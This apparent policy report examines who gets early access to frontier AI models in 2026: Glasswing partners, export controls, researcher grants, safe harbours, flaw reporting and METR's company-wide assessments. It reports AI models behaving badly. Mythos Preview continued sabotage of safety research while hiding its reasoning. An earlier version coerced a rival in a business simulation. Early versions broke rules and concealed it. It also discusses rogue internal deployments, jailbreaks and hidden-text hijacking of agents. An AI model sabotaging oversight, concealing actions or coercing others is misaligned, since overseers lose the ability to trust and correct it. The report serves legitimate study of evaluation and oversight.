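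Executive Order 14409 did not give the government the power to require a permit for AI models. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the government already had export-control powers, and it used them against Anthropic. It only made a request to OpenAI, and when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

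Conner's account is weaker on why Anthropic was punished. He writes that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards and says it had worked closely with officials for weeks. The export controls followed a jailbreak report, so there was at least a security reason for them, and Conner himself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The June events therefore don't show that a developer who refuses early access will lose its product, but they do show that the government can take a model off the market within hours, which a developer's lawyers should take into account when the next request arrives.

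On balance, the critics seem right about how the system worked in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had a model ready, waited for the government's consent and then launched it broadly. But unlike a proper licensing system, this one has no criteria, deadlines or appeals process that outsiders can see. Conner points out that a president could easily abuse it. The government could let one party's national committee have a new model before an election but not the other's, or hold back one company's model while its competitor launches.

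Most people in this argument accept that the government should have some power over models. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe launches through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

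### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change that keeps the order's structure. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, without outside review to catch mistakes, and that "trusted partner" has no public definition, so nobody can check whether a company deserved its early access.

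It suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under contract. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

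These centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Many rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre might hesitate to contradict the NSA director in public. It could still find technical errors in the benchmark, which are probably the more common problem. Adding an assessor would also take time. The federation considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist, but if the assessment used up part of the 30 days, the government's own testers would have less time with the model.

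The published criteria would be cheaper and might help more people. A bank or hospital could find out how to qualify, and competitors could object if the government favoured one company. NIST could also use the criteria to settle whether independent evaluators and allied institutes count as trusted partners, and whether they may start work while the US government is still testing, so UK AISI would at least know when it could begin.

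## What happens when selected companies get a model before researchers do?

Anthropic had chosen its own partners two months before Executive Order 14409 gave "trusted partners" a place in the order of access to models. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a group of organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

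Eleven outside organisations were launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make much of the hardware and software that others rely on. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell network and security products. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

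Anthropic restricted the selected companies to cybersecurity work, such as searching their code for vulnerabilities and staging attacks on their own systems. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also ran classifiers to detect misuse, but didn't let them block anything, to avoid interrupting defenders. The company's safety policy had not required a limited release, so the policy didn't determine who should get the model or when the limits should end.

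Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the export controls suspended it.

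| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | Credits, then $25/$125 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 partners | Credits, then $25/$125 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing partners | $10/$50 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 (the same model with stronger safeguards) | Anyone | $10/$50 |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers, who see findings and patches but can't prompt the model | Standard token rates |
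| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, including individuals | – |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security professionals and life scientists | $8/$40 |

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April but reserved some uses for vetted people through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for organisations that secure critical infrastructure (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*).

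An academic who wanted to study GPT-5.5's honesty could buy access, and needed OpenAI's approval only to study its more dangerous cyber abilities. In April and May, an academic could not buy Anthropic's Mythos Preview for any purpose. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement when it released Fable 5, which at launch passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

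### The head start for defenders

If everyone gets a model like Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers can start searching programs for flaws at the same time as the people who maintain them. An equal start favours attackers, because they need only one working flaw, while a maintainer has to find the flaw, write a patch and wait for users to install it. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. It hoped that giving the model to defenders first would let them use some of that time to fix flaws.

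The blogger thezvi defended the decision on similar grounds in *Claude Mythos*. He argued that if Anthropic had sold the model to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have had previously unknown ways to break into essentially all software.

Security researchers already handle single flaws this way, which they call coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately and waits before publishing. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) describes the usual wait as 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

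Glasswing extends this from a single flaw to a tool that finds flaws, which makes the comparison weaker. The 90-day limit puts pressure on a slow maintainer because the flaw becomes public whether or not there is a patch. Glasswing had no such deadline. Anthropic said it would release Mythos-class models once it had much stronger safeguards, and it was up to Anthropic to decide when they were strong enough. An embargo also covers one flaw, which is safe to disclose once the maintainer has repaired it. A model can keep finding new flaws, so some will remain unfixed however long it is withheld.

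Anthropic also could not control how long the head start lasted. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, which implies a lead of roughly four months over GPT-5.5. The margin of error is wide (3 to 13 months for the Mythos figure alone).

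Some people had thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI says this was partly because several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them, and partly because some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version partners had from 7 April.

### What the partners found, and who counted

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

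These figures come from the organisations that own the software, through Anthropic. Outsiders can't check most of them yet, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

The evidence is better for open-source software, where Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. The model overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported flaws that didn't exist. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws assumes that the unexamined reports will be confirmed at the same rate.

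Far fewer of the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the 90-day periods were far from over, and Anthropic thought it was probably undercounting patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave totals of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed and 97 fixed.

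The main practical weakness of the head-start argument is that a flaw a defender knows about but hasn't patched is still open to an attacker who gets a similar model. Three security bodies concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic accepts that patching is now the bottleneck, and in June it promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

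Epoch AI made a more independent count using public vulnerability records. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The timing fits, but it is less clear how much of the increase the model caused, because spending on finding vulnerabilities also rose sharply, with Anthropic's credits and a similar effort by OpenAI.

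The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools.

If older models could have found most of the flaws, then much of the benefit came from money and attention, which Anthropic could have provided without withholding the model. The case for withholding is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at turning flaws into working attacks, the ability defenders would least want attackers to have.

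### Which independent researchers had access

Some independent evaluators had the model about as early as the first partners. METR and Epoch AI tested it before its April release. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR had an early version for a limited time in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. UK AISI tested the model's cyber abilities. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, and a clinical psychiatrist each contributed to Anthropic's assessment of the model's welfare.

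Andon Labs, which tests how models behave when they run simulated businesses, received only an earlier version of the model. Anthropic wrote that it regretted not being able to provide the final one. In a competition between simulated vending businesses, the earlier version made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older Claude models in the comparison did this. Anthropic expected the final model to behave somewhat better, but Andon Labs couldn't test whether it did.

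At least one academic group got results from Mythos Preview while it was still restricted. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. A model receives a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Academics from four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, designed the benchmark and the method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access and helped run some of the experiments.

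Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview results "in collaboration with Anthropic", and two Anthropic employees are among the paper's authors. This shows that academics could publish about the model when Anthropic was willing to work with them, but it is weak evidence that they could have done so without its consent. Anthropic's system card includes some unflattering results from outside testers, but Anthropic decided whether to include them.

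Everyone else waited 63 days for Fable 5 and then had only three days with it before the export controls. It was also a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic found Mythos 5, on which Fable 5 is built, only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so a finding about Fable 5's cyber abilities may well apply to Mythos Preview. But an outsider who doubted a published claim about Mythos Preview's character or honesty could not repeat the test.

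### What partners leave unexamined

The partners used Mythos Preview for a great deal of real work, and Anthropic drew on feedback from outside pilot users in its alignment assessment. In one respect this was better than a laboratory test, because it exposed flaws in real software such as Firefox. But a company that wants to secure its browser has no particular reason to ask whether the model deceives its users, recognises when it is being tested or could help someone make a biological weapon.

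An outside tester whom Anthropic didn't name ran a test that no bank or browser company would have thought to set up, and the results show what this kind of use can miss. The tester gave two checkpoints of Mythos Preview a record of work in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and watched whether they would continue the sabotage. The earlier checkpoint did so in 12 percent of cases and the later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its written reasoning didn't match its output in 65 percent of cases, which suggests that it was hiding what it was doing. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 percent. The situation was artificial, and Mythos Preview never started such sabotage itself in these tests.

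Partners may also have met problems they weren't in a position to recognise. Some outside pilot users received the early versions of Mythos Preview that caused Anthropic's most severe internal incidents. Anthropic did not know how risky those versions were when it first used them internally. It later found through monitoring that earlier versions had broken a rule and then concealed it in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. A partner would probably not notice behaviour that rare. In April, Anthropic urged partners not to use even the final version where a reckless action could cause damage that was hard to reverse.

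### Advantage, exclusion and scrutiny

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry, and that the developers decided who got it. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access while some of their competitors had to wait, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold the model to other participants through their cloud services. Anthropic benefits too, because a partner that builds its security work around the model during the free period will probably pay for it later.

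Anthropic has responded by sharing the model's results more widely than the model itself. In August, it opened Mythos 5 scans to all its Enterprise customers and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It was also building the model into partners' security products, whose customers might receive a suggested patch but could not tell the model to write an exploit. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk, and it helps small organisations. But it also gives the partners a better product to sell them, so it does little to address the complaint of the partners' competitors. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind.

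Foreign and small organisations have a stronger complaint. The first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies, as The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reported. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 after the June expansion.

The rules have since become clearer, and they are fairly generous at the lowest level. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher or open-source maintainer with a paid account can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year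 old and employ two certified testers. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

An organisation abroad may still be turned down for reasons it can't change. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed criteria that included an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier without new approval for current models, so the choices Anthropic made in April, before it had published any such criteria, still affected who had the most access in the autumn.

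The public also knew little about who was using the model. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That may be justified, since a list of power and water companies with unpatched flaws would interest attackers. Anthropic did publish a detailed system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

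These security concerns are a weak argument against admitting more evaluators. Once about 200 organisations have a model, ten research groups that meet the same security requirements would add little to the risk of a leak. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle. In June it named "safety testers" as a priority for later expansions, and eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported plans to extend the restricted abilities to verified academic researchers. But the verification programs that followed are for people who work in security or the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists no equivalent program for people who want to study the model's own behaviour, although they can now buy the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2.

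## What can researchers find once a model is on sale?

Once a model is on general sale, anyone can pay to study it, though usually with its safeguards on. Researchers who start on launch day may find a flaw before many customers depend on the model. Starting three months later lets them build on other people's methods and on reports of failures in real use, but by then more people have run into the flaw, and the model may already have a successor, as Fable 5.1 did after ten weeks.

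### Credits for studying the models

Some researchers start late because they can't afford to start sooner. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that the cost of thorough research on closed models kept some people out, and that some developers responded by subsidising API access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have such programs.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits for academics, other research organisations and nonprofits that do research. OpenAI wants to support work on topics including alignment, fairness, interpretability and misuse. It reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after a review could wait about four months. The credits work on any publicly available model, so a researcher who already has some can use a new model on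 launch day.

Anthropic also usually gives $1,000, for safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. It reviews applications once a month and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the program doesn't give access to nonpublic models, which Anthropic reserves for a very small number of testing partners. This is a change from 2022, when it began giving selected safety researchers access to Claude before the model was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

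Google's Gemini Academic Program offers credits and higher rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. Google doesn't specify the amount of credit and can withdraw it at its discretion. Google also once advertised fine-tuning and token probabilities to researchers on its page *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. A June copy of the page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that stores technical documentation, mentions neither, though Google may still offer them elsewhere.

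A $1,000 grant pays for a study with a few thousand short prompts, but not for many long tasks. At Fable 5's launch prices, before any discounts, it buys either 20 million output tokens or 100 million input tokens. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt at its simulated network attack, so the grant might not pay for one attempt of that length.

OpenAI puts few limits on what researchers publish. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, the company welcomes papers about its API, including papers on weaknesses and bias, and asks researchers to report any safety or security issue to it immediately. It also says it may take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. Anthropic and Google mention no conditions on publication in their program descriptions.

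### Subscriptions for doing science

Other programs are for scientists who want to use a model in their own field. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced the largest in July 2026, with 10,000 free places at first and 100,000 planned through 2027. Invited collaborators count towards the total, so if every researcher invited the maximum of four, 100,000 places would cover 20,000 research groups of five.

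OpenAI reduced the offer in November. Its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* now describes three Plus subscriptions for up to 12 months, one for the researcher and two for collaborators, while earlier participants keep their original terms. Applicants must have published in one of seven science, engineering or mathematics fields, so an economist who studies how AI affects workers would not qualify. A computer scientist could use the subscription to examine ChatGPT itself, but it is awkward for an experiment that needs thousands of controlled prompts.

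Anthropic has a similar offer of 10,000 subscriptions, and also gives science projects up to $50,000 each in API credits, 50 times its usual grant for safety research. Some scientific work needs a lot of computing, but so does searching for rare failures.

| Program | Purpose | Who can apply | Support | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Studying AI's risks and effects | Academics, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | Every three months |
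| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Studying safety and alignment | Researchers on priority topics | Usually $1,000 in credits | Monthly |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | Both studying and using models | Academics | Credits and higher rate limits | Monthly |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Using models in science | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in seven fields | Three Plus subscriptions for up to 12 months | In rounds |
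| Claude team plan for scientists | Using models in science | Heads of academic or nonprofit research groups | Free seats, or $15 a month for higher limits, for one year | – |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Using models in science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | – |

### Rare failures and real users

Suppose a model fails in some serious way once in a million conversations. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test conversations before launch has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure (1 minus 0.999999 to the power 10,000). A 95 percent chance would take about three million conversations. If each uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, they would cost about $105,000 at Fable 5's launch prices. A $1,000 grant would pay for about 29,000 conversations and give a 3 percent chance.

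A failure that occurred once in a million conversations would occur about 100 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI counts about 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics alone, so a failure that occurred once in a million messages would occur about eight times a week in those subjects.

Someone still has to notice the failures. A user who asks for code may never discover that the model has put a backdoor in it. If users reported one failure in a hundred, the product with 100 failures a day would generate one report a day, and that report would probably go to the developer. Outside researchers can't search users' conversations. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers didn't even share general trends in how people used their models, and recommended collecting this information directly from users.

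The calculation also assumes that every conversation is equally likely to go wrong. Real failures may cluster in one language or around one tool, and a tester who looks there will need far fewer than a million attempts. The main reason to want many independent testers is that they look in different places. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders had found in released models. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and others failed against ordinary persuasion techniques. Researchers also showed that customers could use a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without being detected.

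Developers learn from release too. Two years after opening its API, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had most feared.

Products built on a model can fail in ways that the model alone does not. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which people can use through Anthropic's website, the API or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw, they need to know which version the person used and how that person reached it. One academic group featured by Google tested whether pop-up windows distract Gemini while it operates a computer, a problem that testing with text prompts alone could not reveal.

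### Studies after release

An early example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 with text output only. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) followed in August and focused on the model's voice, but its outside assessments mostly covered text and vision. METR and Apollo Research tested the model after the text launch, to provide what the system card calls "an additional layer of validation". METR gave the model 77 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and computer use, and compared its performance with that of people given different amounts of time.

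Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about what others believe, which a model would need to do to deceive people strategically. The model did well on direct questions about other people's beliefs but poorly when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, which ordinary customers can't arrange.

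The Claude models were the best at keeping to their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to draw out invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Reading individual transcripts was also useful. In one, Opus 4 recognised that the user was trying to extract a password, then printed it while explaining why the user's input didn't match.

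Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, including requests for instructions on making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from its comparison. Some of its prompts came from people looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so they may have been easier for Claude. The results came out on 27 August, almost three weeks after GPT-5 launched. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing research priorities, so the exchange may have changed little. However, some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing.

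Each company was testing a competitor, so neither was a disinterested outsider. METR, a more independent evaluator, occasionally tests released models without the developer's involvement, as it did in early 2025 with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Bans, rate limits and retired models

To test whether a model will produce forbidden content, a researcher has to ask for it, which can break the terms of service. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised existing images. Suspended researchers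 could lose hundreds of dollars, because Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

These accounts come from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so they don't show how common bans are. They also leave out anyone who was too worried to start the research. Some researchers reportedly chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, which would make the models look better in published research than they are.

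The subsidised programs don't solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to follow their usage policies, and OpenAI tells researchers who lose access by mistake to file an appeal. Anthropic can exempt an account from its usual enforcement, but only if the researcher already collaborates closely with one of its employees, who has to start the approval process. A newcomer who wants to study jailbreaks has to apply to Anthropic's bug bounty program instead.

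Rate limits are a smaller obstacle, but they can stretch an experiment over days or weeks. OpenAI's grants don't come with higher limits, so researchers have to request those separately. The longer an experiment takes, the more likely the developer is to change something before it ends.

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts in March and gets harmful advice 60 times, then sends the same prompts in June and gets it 30 times. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But the developer may have retrained the model, added a filter or changed the system prompt, and the researcher can't tell which. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers disclosed too little about versions and filters for others to reproduce research reliably. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell whether individual refusals came from the model, a separate filter or the website.

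When a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can run the experiment again. Other researchers can check saved outputs for scoring errors, but they can't try new prompts to test a different explanation. Recording the exact model version, saving every output and rerunning a fixed set of prompts throughout the study help researchers at least notice if the model changes.

Downloadable models avoid most of these problems, because researchers' copies stay the same and nobody can ban them from using them. This is partly why so much early work on jailbreaks used Meta's Llama 2. But results from downloadable models may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

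### Safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to researchers acting in good faith. Under a "legal safe harbor", a developer would not sue them for bypassing its safeguards, and would waive any terms that forbade the research. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would try not to penalise their accounts, and restore any it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report vulnerabilities promptly, respect other people's privacy, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

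One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, so someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would break the rules and lose that protection. But the developer could not be the only judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic each had under their policies at the time.

Protecting accounts is harder, because an automated system has to react to a dangerous prompt before anyone can investigate. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Their alternative was an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. They acknowledged that a developer could still undermine advance approval by working with only a few organisations or leaving out its critics.

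Even a generous promise from a developer would not protect researchers from criminal law. Some countries prohibit generating certain images for any purpose, including safety testing, so governments would have to provide that protection.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour, which had covered traditional security research, to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues still found its scope unclear.

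In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects security researchers with businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it recognise good-faith research as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party does, CyberScoop reported. A common text saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company, but it protects them only at companies that adopt it.

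Brundage and colleagues want governments as well as developers to create safe harbours. These would cover only people who follow established good practice, so that nobody could use them to escape liability for real harm. Most academics probably face a greater risk of being banned than of being sued, but OpenAI and Anthropic have done less about bans than about lawsuits.

### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and sorted flaws into different categories, so a researcher couldn't reuse a report unchanged.

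This matters most for flaws that affect several companies' models. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher has to contact each company separately. If the researcher tells only one, the others may stay vulnerable without knowing it.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, for sending one report to many recipients. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal process and directs the researcher to the right authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Other reports have only six compulsory fields. The researcher can then download the report or send it to chosen developers, security agencies and public databases.

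The tool accepts reports of any kind of flaw, an approach that draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Several organisations have agreed to receive reports through the tool. But its creators have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster, and it can't make a company act on a report.

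Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, give researchers a stronger reason to report, but the developer decides which flaws count. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to get round account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological misuse, that researchers can apply to join. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty pays for jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply for that too.

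OpenAI also sets a minimum success rate for some flaws. An attack that uses hidden text on a web page to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes an attack that works once in a hundred attempts, even though an attacker who could reach a million users' agents might hijack 10,000 of them.

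## Should outside access begin before a company uses the model itself?

A developer's staff have often worked with a model for weeks or months before customers can buy it. For this reason, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that safety systems should not be built around the launch. METR thinks a powerful model is more like a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory has to secure long before anyone uses it, than like a car, which the maker crash-tests before sale because the main danger is to its users.

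### Risks that begin inside the company

A thief can steal a model as soon as the developer has trained it, and METR considers theft much harder to reverse than the other risks. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by switching off the service, as Anthropic did in June, and it can stop its own staff from using the model too. But someone could still steal the file. Employees could also misuse a model, and a test just before launch can't prevent misuse that has already happened.

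The danger from agents that pursue unintended goals also starts with internal use, or even during training. Such an agent might sabotage AI research or copy itself off the company's hardware. It could probably do more lasting damage inside the company than at a customer's office, because it works close to the code and computers that produce the next model. If a model speeds up AI research, the developer benefits as soon as its own researchers start using it. If outside researchers first get access at launch, the model may already have helped to build its successor by the time they measure this effect.

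Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face break-in of July, arguing that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place agents run and what staff do when they see worrying behaviour. An evaluator with access only to the model can't find these things out, however long that access lasts.

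Testing before launch still matters because the public may misuse the model. A developer knows who its employees are and can monitor them, but a product on general sale reaches huge numbers of strangers, some of whom will try to use it for cybercrime. The filters and account checks meant to stop them are usually finished only shortly before launch, so evaluators can't fully test them much earlier. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary, but it complained that safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, had concentrated on these tests and neglected the rest.

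METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. A stricter rule would make outsiders finish their work before any employee could use the model, but that would not be enough by itself. By monitoring early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model broke rules and concealed it. A few weeks of tests would probably have missed them. Outsiders would need to see the model before internal use spreads, and also see how it behaves once staff rely on it.

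### Assessing companies instead of launches

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a public assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own evaluations, wrote a private report for each company, and agreed with each one which non-public details it could disclose before writing the public report. The schedule did not depend on any launch, and METR tentatively plans to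 repeat this in late 2026.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

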